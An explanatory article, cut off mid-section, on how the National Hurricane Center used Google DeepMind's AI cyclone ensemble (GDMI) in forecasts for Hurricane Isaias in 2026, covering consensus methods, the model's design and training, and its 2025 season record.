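# How the National Hurricane Center used Google DeepMind's model in its Hurricane Isaias forecasts

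## How the Hurricane Center makes a forecast

Hurricane Isaias crossed the Gulf in October 2026 and struck the Florida Panhandle near Destin. It became a hurricane late on 7 October, northwest of the Yucatán Peninsula, and moved east-northeast before turning north toward the US coast. Where it would come ashore depended on that turn, which computer models predicted differently. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 a.m. Central time on 8 October, said that models that calculate the weather from physical equations put the storm farther west than AI models, which learn from past weather. Isaias reached Category 3 on the five-category scale of hurricane winds but had weakened to Category 2 by the time it came ashore, according to Ynet's *First hurricane to hit US in two years* (2026). The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical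 Cyclone Update* (2026) put the landfall at about 8:30 p.m. on 9 October, with sustained winds of 105 mph.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) is the US government office that issues official forecasts and warnings for tropical cyclones, including hurricanes, in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. During Isaias, its forecasters wrote that their track forecast relied on both HCCA, a blend of several models that corrects for their past errors, and the average of many forecasts from an AI model by Google DeepMind. The significance of that statement depends on how NHC makes a forecast.

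### The six-hour cycle

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each active storm on a six-hour cycle. The cycles start at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the official forecast comes out about three hours later. *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) gives the example of a cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC and ends when the forecast is released at 15:00. In those three hours, the forecaster on duty, called a hurricane specialist, determines the storm's current position and strength, reviews the models, chooses the future positions and wind speeds to forecast, and writes the forecast.

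Forecasters have to work out a storm's current state from measurements. Before the 4 a.m. discussion on 8 October, an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped an instrument into the southwest quadrant of Isaias. It measured an average wind of 76 knots (about 87 mph) through a 150-meter layer, and NHC upgraded the storm to a hurricane based on that reading. A second aircraft then scanned the winds with Doppler radar, and forecaster Papin, who signed the discussion, estimated a maximum sustained wind of 70 knots. The official forecast appeared below the text as a table of positions and winds at 12-hour and later 24-hour intervals. Those hours count from the start of the forecast cycle at 06:00 UTC, so the "12-hour" position was nine hours away when the forecast was released to the public at 09:00 UTC.

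An advisory is the full set of products the National Hurricane Center issues at the end of a forecast cycle. The public advisory gives the storm's position, strength and movement in plain language, along with the hazards and the warnings in force. The forecast discussion gives the reasoning. According to *NHC Forecast Model Information*, an older web page by the center, the discussion explains the official forecast and the specific models that went into it. The page also says the center didn't draw the model tracks on a public map because such maps could confuse people and undercut the official forecast. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) notes that discussions sometimes describe the forecaster's confidence, but only in words, and proposes a numerical measure to accompany those descriptions.

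NHC uses its forecast to issue watches and warnings for particular stretches of coast. A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible there, and a hurricane warning means that forecasters expect them. On the morning of 8 October, the hurricane warning for Isaias covered about 200 miles of coast, from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the line between Bay and Gulf counties in Florida. A separate storm surge warning, for dangerous flooding from the sea, extended farther in both directions. The warnings cover this much coast because hurricanes are wide and the forecast track may be wrong. When something important happens between advisories, NHC issues a short update, as it did at landfall.

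### Models, ensembles and averages

Forecasters call everything they consult "guidance" and each item of it an "aid." Each aid appears in NHC's system under a short code, usually four letters long.

Physics-based models are the oldest of the large-scale forecasting tools, and they need a supercomputer to run. They divide the atmosphere into a grid, start from an estimate of current conditions, and solve the equations of motion and heat to calculate how the weather will change, one time step at a time. Grid points are about 13 km apart in the US Global Forecast System (GFS) and about 9 km apart in the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Specialized hurricane models add a finer grid over the storm. In one version of the US government's hurricane model, the points on that grid are less than 2 km apart.

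AI models also start from current conditions, but they then apply relationships between pressure, wind, temperature and other variables that they learned from decades of past weather. DeepMind's model uses a grid of about 28 km. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett emphasizes the speed of AI models. He also says that the two kinds of model make different kinds of error, which he considers valuable to a forecaster. NHC also keeps much simpler statistical models, such as CLIPER5, which predicts a storm's track from little more than its location, recent motion and strength and the date. Forecasters no longer rely on CLIPER5 to predict tracks, but they use it as a baseline for evaluating other forecasts.

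Any of the big systems can also produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same storm. In a physics-based system, the differences come from small changes to the starting conditions or to the calculation. NHC's listing of June 2026 gives 50 members for the ECMWF ensemble and 31 for the GFS ensemble. The spread between members gives an idea of the uncertainty, and their average, the ensemble mean, is a single track that forecasters can compare with others. GDMI, the aid that the Isaias forecasters repeatedly cited, is the mean of 50 members of the DeepMind ensemble. A weakness of the mean is that if half the members take a storm to Alabama and half to the Florida Panhandle, it goes between the two, perhaps where no member went.

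A consensus averages forecasts from different systems. NHC's standard track consensus, TVCN, is the equally weighted average of up to six aids: GDMI, the GFS ensemble mean, the ECMWF and British global models, and two regional hurricane models. It requires at least two of them.

Averaging works because errors partly cancel, and how well they cancel depends on how alike they are. Suppose that N models have errors of the same typical size σ, with no shared bias, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

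σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

If six models each tend to miss by 60 miles and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of their forecasts will tend to miss by about 24 miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will tend to miss by 55 miles, only 5 miles less than a single model. A new model whose errors differ from the others' can therefore improve a consensus even if it is no more accurate than they are. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) tested this with four AI models older than DeepMind's cyclone model. Adding any one of them to a consensus of six physics-based aids improved the track forecast by up to 5% at the longer ranges. Adding all four improved it by 11% at five days.

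TVCN gives its six members equal weight, which matters for a storm like Isaias because five of them are physics-based. If those five place a storm at 88.0°W and GDMI, the AI model, places it at 86.5°W, the consensus is 87.75°W. That is only 0.25° from the physics-based models but 1.25° from GDMI. A forecaster who thinks the AI model is right has to depart from the simple average.

### Adjusting a run that arrives late

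A full physics-based model takes hours to run. The GFS run that starts from conditions at 12:00 UTC, for example, reaches the forecaster at about 16:00, an hour after the official forecast has gone out. NHC calls such a model "late". AI models run much faster, but DeepMind's still has to wait for its starting conditions from ECMWF.

The forecaster could fall back on the 06:00 run, but by 12:00 the storm is rarely exactly where that run had put it. So NHC slides the old forecast until it fits. It takes the position that the 06:00 run predicted for 12:00, compares it with the observed position, and adds the difference to every later point on the track. It matches the wind speed to the observed value as well. Here is an invented case in which the storm turns out to be 0.2° north and 0.3° east of where the old run expected it:

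| Time | 06:00 run as computed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 UTC, now | 24.0°N 90.0°W | 24.2°N 89.7°W (observed) |
| 24 hours from now | 26.5°N 88.8°W | 26.7°N 88.5°W |
| 48 hours from now | 30.0°N 88.0°W | 30.2°N 87.7°W |

At the latitude of the northern Gulf coast, 0.3° of longitude is about 18 miles, which is enough to matter to a town. The correction takes almost no effort, but it adds no new information about the weather around the storm. It moves the path without changing its shape, so if the 06:00 run showed the storm turning north too early, the adjusted version will too.

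For historical reasons, forecasters call the adjusted versions interpolated models. A final "I" in the code marks them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's guide. In its technical summary, the National Hurricane Center (2009) already listed GFSI, from the GFS, and EMXI, from ECMWF, as adjusted versions of the previous cycle's runs. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) describes current aids from the US hurricane models in the same way. NHC follows this pattern for the DeepMind aid, listing both GDMN, the ensemble mean as it comes from the model, and GDMI, the adjusted version.

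### The corrected consensus, HCCA

The simple consensus gives the same weight to a model that has missed by 100 miles all year as to one that has missed by 40. NHC introduced the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) in 2015 to address this. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* that human forecasters rely on corrected consensus models more than on any other guidance.

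Simon, Penny and colleagues (2018), in *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*, explain that HCCA gives its input models unequal coefficients, which it derives from a set of training forecasts. The statistical tool is multiple linear regression on the previous few hurricane seasons, as DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite*, add. The method resembles an older blend from Florida State University, the superensemble, with inputs and a setup that suit NHC, according to Penny, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *A Description of the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Corrected Consensus Approach*. Krishnamurti and Simon (2012), in *FSU Multimodel Ensembles for HFIP*, wrote the superensemble's formula as follows, and HCCA's own may differ from it in detail:

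S = Ō + a₁(F₁ − F̄₁) + a₂(F₂ − F̄₂) + … + a_N(F_N − F̄_N)

S is the corrected forecast of one quantity, such as the storm's longitude in 48 hours. Ō is the average of what past storms actually did. F₁ is the first model's new forecast, F̄₁ is the average of its past forecasts, and a₁ is its coefficient. The calculation runs like this:

1. Collect each model's past forecasts at a given range, together with what the storms went on to do.
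2. Work out the averages Ō, F̄₁, F̄₂ and so on.
3. Find the coefficients that make the formula fit the past best, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared differences between S and what happened.
4. When a new storm comes, put the models' new forecasts into the formula with those coefficients.

In its real-time forecasts from 2004 to 2006, the Florida State team repeated this for every six hours of the forecast period and kept separate coefficients for track and intensity, according to Krishnamurti, Biswas and colleagues.

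This example shows the arithmetic with two models and four past storms. The numbers are invented and represent the miles each storm moved east in 48 hours.

| Storm | What happened | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 250 | 280 |
| 4 | 400 | 390 | 460 |
| Average | 250 | 220 | 290 |

Model A has put storms 30 miles too far west on average, and Model B 40 miles too far east. Take those biases out and A still misses by 20 miles each time, while B misses by anything from 20 to 60. The regression rewards A for being steadier, with a coefficient of 0.81 against 0.16 for B. Now a fifth storm arrives. A has it moving 180 miles east and B has it moving 390:

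S = 250 + 0.81 × (180 − 220) + 0.16 × (390 − 290) = 250 − 32 + 16 = 234 miles

A plain average of the two forecasts would have been 285. Removing only the biases would have changed A's forecast to 210 and B's to 350, for an average of 280. So nearly all of the move toward A comes from the unequal coefficients.

With this formula, a corrected consensus can fall outside the range of its inputs, unlike a simple average. If every input had put past storms too far west, the correction could place the new track east of all of them. A corrected consensus of mostly physics-based models can therefore differ from what those models predict.

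HCCA's accuracy also depends on how closely the present resembles the past. Lowry describes corrected consensus models as removing biases in real time. NHC does apply HCCA's coefficients afresh in each cycle, but the coefficients come from earlier seasons. The formula therefore doesn't adjust for a model that is performing poorly on the current storm, or one that its developers rebuilt over the winter.

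In its first season, HCCA was the most skillful model for Atlantic tracks up to 48 hours ahead. Simon and colleagues found that the main ECMWF model and the GFS ensemble mean had the largest track coefficients on average that year. They also reran HCCA on the storms of 2011 to 2015 to measure each input's contribution, and found that the ECMWF model helped the track forecasts most. NHC's June 2026 list of HCCA's eleven inputs does not include GDMI.

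### What a forecaster means by weight

The weight a forecaster gives an aid is different from HCCA's coefficients, which are numbers that a computer applies the same way every time. Papin wrote on 8 October that the track continued to lean more on GDMI and HCCA because they had been the best track guidance of the year, meaning that the official track stayed close to those aids. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes no numerical weights for its official forecast, which it describes as the product of all the available guidance and the forecaster's experience.

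A reader also can't work out the weights from the published track. Suppose the physics-based models put a storm at 88.4°W, HCCA puts it at 87.0°W, DeepMind's GDMI puts it at 86.6°W, and the official forecast is 87.2°W. Six parts HCCA to one part physics gives exactly that position, but so does two parts GDMI to one part physics. The DeepMind model could therefore have counted for nothing or for two thirds of the forecast. The forecaster may not have had any proportions in mind, either, and may have used judgment to draw the track slightly west of HCCA and GDMI.

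Forecasters also take into account the forecast that NHC issued six hours earlier. They try to change the forecast gradually from one advisory to the next, a habit they call continuity. Models often swing one way in one run and back in the next, and if the official forecast followed every swing, towns would prepare, stand down and prepare again. So if the guidance jumps 60 miles east, a forecaster may move the official track 30 miles and wait. If the next cycle's models hold their new position, the forecaster moves the track the rest of the way. If they swing back, there is little to undo. When the jump was right, though, this approach delays the full correction. Hogsett says the official forecast is consistent as well as skillful, and better over many storms than any single model, though Lowry reports that DeepMind's model beat it at nearly every forecast range in 2025.

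Continuity between forecasts makes a phrase like Papin's harder to interpret. According to the 8 October discussion, the new track was very close to the previous one, and the guidance had changed little since the previous cycle. Staying near GDMI and HCCA therefore produced much the same track as staying near the last forecast. The two approaches differ only when the aids shift and the forecaster has to decide how far to follow them.

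## How the DeepMind cyclone model works

WeatherNext Cyclones produces the 50 forecasts behind GDMI, each covering the whole planet's weather for 15 days. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) described the system's core, a general weather model. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) described the full system, which predicts storms along with the weather around them. Four people who work at NHC, including Wallace Hogsett, co-wrote the second paper, so it isn't an outside assessment for NHC's purposes.

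### One forecast, six hours at a time

DeepMind's model starts each forecast from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. ECMWF produces them by combining recent observations with its own physics-based model. For each of about a million grid points, a snapshot gives the temperature, humidity, wind and height of the air at 13 pressure levels, plus surface values such as sea-level pressure and sea temperature. DeepMind's model also receives maps of land and terrain, the time of day and the time of year. It does not receive NHC's estimate of a storm's position or strength, so a hurricane appears in its input only as an area of low pressure and strong wind in ECMWF's data.

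A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, come from training. This one has about 180 million of them. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page for an independent adaptation of the model, gives the dimensions of a single pass:

1. The network transfers the grid values to a mesh of 40,962 points, spread almost evenly over the globe about 120 km apart.
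2. In 24 successive layers, it updates the values at each mesh point using those of other points up to 32 links away.
3. It transfers the result back to the grid as the state of the atmosphere six hours later.

The new state then replaces the older of the two snapshots, and the network runs again. Sixty passes make a 15-day forecast. If Xᵗ is the state of the atmosphere after t steps and T is the number of steps, then

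p(X¹, …, Xᵀ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = p(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × p(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × p(Xᵀ | Xᵀ⁻¹, Xᵀ⁻²)

The probability of a sequence of weather states is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step depends only on the two states before it. This formula does not include the equations of motion. A 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's specialized chips, and many forecasts can run at the same time.

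Errors can build up in this loop because every pass after the first works from the network's own output. In the last stage of training, DeepMind therefore had the network run up to eight steps in a row, covering up to two days of weather, and scored every step. Alet and colleagues found that networks trained only on single steps also forecast well but, in rare cases, drifted into physically impossible weather at long range.

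### From weather maps to a storm track

At each step the network also produces 16 maps about cyclones. One shows where a storm center is likely to be. The others give the highest sustained wind and central pressure a storm there would have, the distance from its center to its strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots would extend in each quadrant.

A separate program, the tracker, turns these maps into a track. In live use, it starts from the storm's observed position and follows the storm from one map to the next, reading its wind and size from each. It can place the storm's center between grid points, which helps at short range, when a typical error is not much larger than the 28 km grid spacing.

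The storm maps don't feed into the next step. If the network puts a storm's highest wind too low at 24 hours, the error doesn't affect the 30-hour forecast. A mistake in the large-scale winds that steer the storm does carry forward. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the second paper, a referee pointed to this one-way link and asked why one network had to predict both the weather and the storm, when a second model could estimate the storm's strength from the first one's weather forecast.

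Changing the tracker can change a forecast even when the network stays the same. DeepMind's first tracker averaged the wind and size values over an area around the center, which blurred them. On 25 September 2025, during the model's first live season, DeepMind replaced it with a version that interpolates the values at the center itself and is less likely to jump to the wrong place. Alet and colleagues report that the change noticeably improved forecasts of intensity and greatly improved forecasts of how far the winds extend.

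### How one starting point gives 50 forecasts

Unlike the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, DeepMind's all start from the same conditions, and random numbers make them diverge.

Before each step of each member, the computer draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve centered on zero. They adjust the scale and offset of the values passing through every layer of the network. In effect, each draw produces a slightly different network:

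θ = θ* + Δε

Here ε is the set of 32 random numbers, θ* is the network's central set of parameters, and Δ determines how far each random number shifts each parameter. Training sets both θ* and Δ.

The same 32 numbers apply across the whole globe. If each grid point had its own, a member could put a storm's lowest pressure in one place and its winds in another. Because only 32 numbers drive the variation in 87 million output values, the weather in different places has to vary together. Alet and colleagues speculate that this leads the network to learn physically consistent variations. A referee doubted that training on one grid point at a time would produce realistic patterns. The tests are mostly reassuring. When the researchers averaged the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, the new model beat GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model, for every variable, area size and forecast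 range. But some fields, especially humidity high in the atmosphere, show a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's mesh.

The ensemble also uses four separate networks, which DeepMind trained from different random starting values. Their predictions can differ where the training data are inconclusive. Each ensemble member uses a single network for all its steps. In live runs, each network produces 16 members, and the system keeps 50 of the 64, with 13 from each of two networks and 12 from each of the other two. For the large ensemble, each network produces 240 more members, and the system keeps 1,000 of the resulting 1,024.

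The extra members make little difference to an average like GDMI. If members typically fall 60 miles from the true average, chance shifts a 50-member mean by about 8 miles and a 1,000-member mean by about 2. The extra members matter much more for unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from a 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time, but will appear in about 10 members of a 1,000-member ensemble.

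### The score used in training

In training, the network makes forecasts for past dates, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce a penalty for being wrong. If the penalty counted only the size of the miss, the network would have no reason to produce a spread of outcomes. DeepMind uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole range of a forecast against the single value that occurred:

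CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The observed value is y, and F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A forecast that puts all its probability on the right value scores 0, and one that puts it all on a wrong value scores the absolute difference between that value and y.

The network gives samples rather than a formula for F, so training uses an equivalent for N sampled forecasts x₁ to x_N:

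(1/N) Σ|xₙ − y| − [1 / (2N(N − 1))] Σ|xₙ − xₘ|

The first sum runs over the samples and gives their average miss. The second runs over all ordered pairs and gives credit for differences between them. DeepMind trains with two samples at a time, which reduces the score to

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose that the wind at some point will be either 50 or 70 knots, with equal chances, and that nothing in the starting data indicates which. These are the average scores of three ways to forecast it, where lower is better:

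| Each sample is | Average miss | Credit for spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 or 70 at random | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 or 80 at random | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The first two forecasts miss by the same amount on average, but the second scores better because its spread matches the real uncertainty. The third spreads too widely and loses that advantage. CRPS is "strictly proper", which means a forecaster can get the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

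DeepMind computes the score for every variable at every grid point and takes a weighted average. This trains the model to represent uncertainty, but GDMI omits that uncertainty because it is a mean.

### Training data and storm strength

Most of the training data describe ordinary weather. The largest set is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. DeepMind used ERA5 data from 1979 to early 2018, at six-hour intervals. DeepMind then trained the network on the starting conditions of ECMWF's live forecasts from 2016 onward, because the network would need to use the same kind of data in real forecasts.

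The storm records come from the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS), a collection of best tracks. A best track is an agency's account of a storm's path and strength, compiled afterwards from all the available measurements. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reports nearly 5,000 storms over 45 years. Since the records are tables and the network works with maps, DeepMind redrew each storm center as a smooth bump on the grid. DeepMind trained the network on global weather alone, using a coarser grid, for the first 500,000 of about 575,000 steps, and added the storm records after that.

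NHC estimated the wind speeds in these records for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, so the model learned to reproduce NHC's judgment of how strong past storms were.

Storm records matter for intensity because data on a 28 km grid smooth out the small ring of extreme wind around a hurricane's eye. The highest wind in a forecast on that grid will therefore be too low, even if the forecast is otherwise good. ECMWF's AI model has this problem. It predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple statistical baseline, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

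Training on storm records improves the model's intensity forecasts almost entirely because the network learns to predict the recorded wind speed directly, not because it models cyclones better in general. Alet and colleagues tested this on storms from 2023. They first compared networks trained with and without storm records, taking tracks and intensities from the ordinary weather maps in both cases. The records slightly improved track forecasts beyond five days and made almost no difference to intensity. Alet and colleagues then took one network trained with the records and compared the intensities from its weather maps with those from its storm maps, which were clearly better.

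That result partly supports the referee who asked why one network should predict both track and intensity. ECMWF has since tried the alternative in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, where a second model learns and corrects the errors of the AI weather forecast. The second model performed about as well as the leading systems on 2025 storms that were not in its training data. Local 10 reports that the correction cut the intensity error to a third, though so far it works only for ECMWF's single AI forecast and not for the ensemble. DeepMind's design gets track and intensity from one system, but that doesn't seem to be the only way to get realistic wind speeds from a coarse grid.

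DeepMind's small version uses an even coarser grid, with points 111 km apart. That spacing is wider than the core of most hurricanes, yet this version beat earlier models on most measures of track, intensity and size. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the models predict intensity so well at such resolutions.

### The test on the storms of 2023 and 2024

DeepMind tested the model on the 2023 and 2024 seasons. To keep the test storms out of the training data, it used a version trained on data through 2022 for the 2023 season and one trained on data through 2023 for the 2024 season.

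The researchers compared the cyclone model mainly with ECMWF's ensemble (ENS), the US government's high-resolution Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), and GenCast. They followed NHC's rules for comparing models, which count a forecast only if every model in the comparison still predicted the storm's existence at that lead time and the real storm was tropical or subtropical at the time. In the comparison with HAFS and other regional hurricane models, which covered the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, this left 718 forecasts at one day and 216 at five days. Forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so the researchers resampled whole storms rather than individual forecasts when they checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

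In those two basins, the DeepMind mean for five days ahead was on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than the ENS mean. Google DeepMind said this made its five-day forecasts as accurate as ENS forecasts for three and a half days ahead.

The 2026 paper gives a smaller gain, 27 hours, for storms worldwide. At the forecast range where the average error of ENS reached 300 km, the DeepMind model's average error was about 100 km smaller, and it took another 27 hours to reach 300 km. By the same measure, ENS had gained about 22 hours between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. DeepMind bases its claims of an extra day of accuracy and a decade of progress on these figures. But its model learned from ECMWF's data and starts every forecast from them, so the 27-hour gain builds on the progress that ECMWF had already made.

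According to the paper, the DeepMind model's average intensity error reached 15 knots 40 hours later in the forecast than that of HWRF, an older US hurricane model since superseded by HAFS. The DeepMind model also had a lower average intensity error than HAFS at nearly every forecast range, but its advantage was less consistent than for track, and HAFS came closer to the true wind speed in a fair number of cases.

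In the test, the researchers treated ENS results as available 6 hours after the run's start time. This helped ENS, because its results normally reach forecasters after about 12 hours. Comparing the DeepMind model's ensemble mean with a single run such as HAFS helped the DeepMind model, because averaging cancels some of the error. The researchers acknowledge this but say forecasters use ensemble means in the same way.

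One referee objected to comparing the models only when all of them still had the storm in their forecasts. A system that often lost storms but forecast the rest well would look better than it should, so the referee asked for each system's hit rate. The paper also includes separate tests of storm probabilities that count all of a model's forecasts, and the DeepMind model beat ENS on those too. The same referee found little evidence for the paper's claimed 15-day range, since most results stopped at five days. The published supplement extends some of them to seven or ten days. The limited evidence at longer ranges matters little for a storm like Isaias, which made landfall two days after becoming a hurricane.

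For NHC, the larger limitation is that the model was compared with ENS rather than the official forecast. The official forecast already drew on HCCA, other consensus aids and the forecaster's judgment, so a one-day gain over ENS did not mean a one-day gain over NHC. Only live seasons could show how the model compared with those, and in 2025 and 2026 its track forecasts beat the official ones at most lead times.

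### Versions and the source of GDMI

Google has released several related models under similar names. It publishes forecasts from most of them on Weather Lab, its public website for experimental weather forecasts.

| Date | Model or change | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | First live cyclone model, later published as WeatherNext Cyclones | 50 |
| 25 September 2025 | New tracker with the same network | 50 |
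| October 2025 | WeatherNext 2, a general weather model of the same design | 64 |
| 2026 season | Large ensemble from the cyclone model | 1,000 |
| 6 August 2026 | Public release of code and weights for both models | chosen by the user |
| By 10 September 2026 | Storm tracks from the experimental WeatherNext 3 on Weather Lab | 64 |

NHC had a 1,000-member DeepMind ensemble for experimental use in 2025, although Google DeepMind presents the 1,000-member ensemble as new for 2026. Slides from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NHC's parent agency, show guidance from 19 October 2025 that used 1,000 DeepMind members to estimate where the storm that became Hurricane Melissa might form.

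The August 2026 release includes the model's weights, or trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. According to Hugging Face, the release has separate versions trained through 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the last ran live in the 2025 season. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the tests on the 2023 and 2024 storms with versions that weren't trained on those storms.

WeatherNext 3 is a larger change. It takes in raw satellite images, produces a new forecast every hour and predicts surface wind at a resolution of 10 km, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*. Local 10 showed WeatherNext 3's storm tracks on Weather Lab in September 2026, but Google's guide to the site lists only WeatherNext Cyclones as the source of Google's cyclone tracks.

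The version of the model that supplied GDMI during Isaias in October 2026 is undocumented, but WeatherNext Cyclones is the most likely source. The National Hurricane Center's model list describes GDMI as the mean of 50 members on a 28 km grid, from a model trained on ERA5 and IBTrACS and then on ECMWF's live starting conditions. That description matches WeatherNext Cyclones and doesn't fit WeatherNext 3. But the list dates from 1 June 2026, four months before the storm, and Google could have changed the model that supplied GDMI in the meantime. Google's guides don't confirm the version either.

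## The model's first season at the Hurricane Center, 2025

In March 2025, two of the model's developers, Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson, visited NHC's headquarters in Miami to preview it for forecasters. Meares (2025) describes the meeting in *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, an article on Google's blog. A hurricane specialist at the meeting had suggested in an earlier paper that track forecasting might be near its limit. Andersson remembers him calling the model's performance potentially revolutionary. On 12 June, DeepMind began releasing live forecasts on its Weather Lab website, and forecasters at NHC and the UK Met Office used them in real time.

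### How the forecasts reached NHC

Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) that NHC tested the model on past storms from the 2022 to 2024 hurricane seasons, and that the results were similar to the model's later results in live use. Such tests can show how accurate a model is, but not whether its output will arrive on time every six hours or what forecasters will do when it disagrees with all their other guidance.

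Forecasters could view all of the model's 50 ensemble members on a map, either on Weather Lab or in an experimental version of the National Weather Service's display software, which also showed an AI ensemble from NOAA. They also received the model's output as GDMI, another aid in NHC's system. Alet and colleagues assume that a DeepMind run reaches forecasters about six hours after its starting time, soon enough for NHC to adjust it for the next cycle.

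The forecasters influenced the website's design. While demonstrating it to one of them, Olivia Graham, a product manager at Google Research, learned that much of the job concerns storms that haven't formed yet. Her team then added an "expert mode" that maps where cyclones might form. According to Meares, each small circle on that map represents a chance of about 2%, or one member of a 50-member ensemble.

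The model was still experimental in 2025. Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, called the year a season of experimentation in his National Weather Service interview. He said NHC and its partners tested the AI models before using any of them for operational decisions, and began to use them as guidance during the season as forecasters gained experience. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's annual review of its own accuracy, says 2025 was the first year that NHC used AI weather models in real-time operations. It adds that forecasts from some of these models did not always arrive in time for routine use. GDMI was missing for the first two Atlantic storms of the year and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

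DeepMind's model did not learn from its mistakes and correct itself during the season, though Lowry wrote in November that models of this kind can. The only change that Alet and colleagues report during the season is the new tracker of 25 September, introduced between Hurricanes Erin and Melissa.

### Hurricane Erin

The model's first big test was Hurricane Erin in August. Erin's intensity was also hard to forecast because its winds increased by 75 knots in 24 hours, according to *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a set of slides by NHC forecaster Reinhart.

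James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled the errors of the main models and the official forecast across all forecasts for Erin. Up to 72 hours ahead, GDMI had the lowest track error on his chart and beat every other model on intensity. It also did better than HCCA and the other corrected consensus aids. Beyond 72 hours, GDMI was still competitive, but NOAA's physics-based hurricane model, HAFS, was more accurate for both track and intensity. Franklin is not a fully independent judge, since he later co-wrote DeepMind's 2026 paper on the model.

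GDMI had a low average error for Erin, but like many other models, it mistimed the most important part of the track, the storm's turn north and then out to sea. Lowry writes that HCCA timed the turn much better, even though its average error was larger.

Forecasters can divide a track error into two parts. The along-track error measures how far ahead of or behind schedule the storm was, and the cross-track error measures how far it was to the left or right of the predicted path. If these are a and c, the straight-line distance d between the forecast position and the real one is roughly

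d = √(a² + c²)

Lowry reports that HCCA did better on both parts but worse in total. Under the formula, that is impossible for any single forecast, but it can happen in averages over many forecasts, for instance if one model makes a few very large errors and is otherwise nearly perfect, while the other makes moderate errors every time.

Lowry suggests the DeepMind model may have missed the turn because its training rewarded a small straight-line distance. That doesn't fit its actual training, in which DeepMind minimized a probability score computed separately at each grid point. Averaging could also explain the miss, because the mean of 50 tracks that turn sharply at different times is a track with one slow, wide turn.

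### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October as a 45-knot tropical storm with a lopsided structure, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025). CIMSS's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa makes landfall on Jamaica* (2025), a satellite analysis from the University of Wisconsin, puts its landfall in southwestern Jamaica at around 17:00 UTC on 28 October. Melissa was then one of the strongest hurricanes ever recorded in the Atlantic, with winds of 160 knots (185 mph). Reinhart counts 93 deaths across the Caribbean.

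The first problem for forecasters was Melissa's track. The GFS predicted that the storm would organize quickly, which could have allowed it to turn northeast over Hispaniola. If wind shear (a change of wind with height) kept it weak and lopsided, it would probably stall and then drift west. On the afternoon of 21 October, the forecaster expected the shear to continue and chose a track closer to the second outcome. The forecaster described this track as a blend of the DeepMind mean, HCCA and a simple consensus, in a discussion quoted in *NATL*, a thread on the Storm2K weather forum (cycloneye, 2025).

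The forecaster was right to doubt the GFS, which kept predicting a turn out to sea that never came. Its five-day forecasts for Melissa missed by 500 miles on average, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The official five-day forecasts missed by about 115 miles. The forecaster also had a physical reason to doubt the GFS, and two other aids besides DeepMind's supported the decision. The official track issued on the morning of 24 October, four days before landfall, passed over western Jamaica and was 13 miles off. GDMI did about as well as the official forecast on Melissa's track, or slightly better, and Reinhart says it beat every other individual model by a wide margin.

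NHC raised its intensity forecast in steps:

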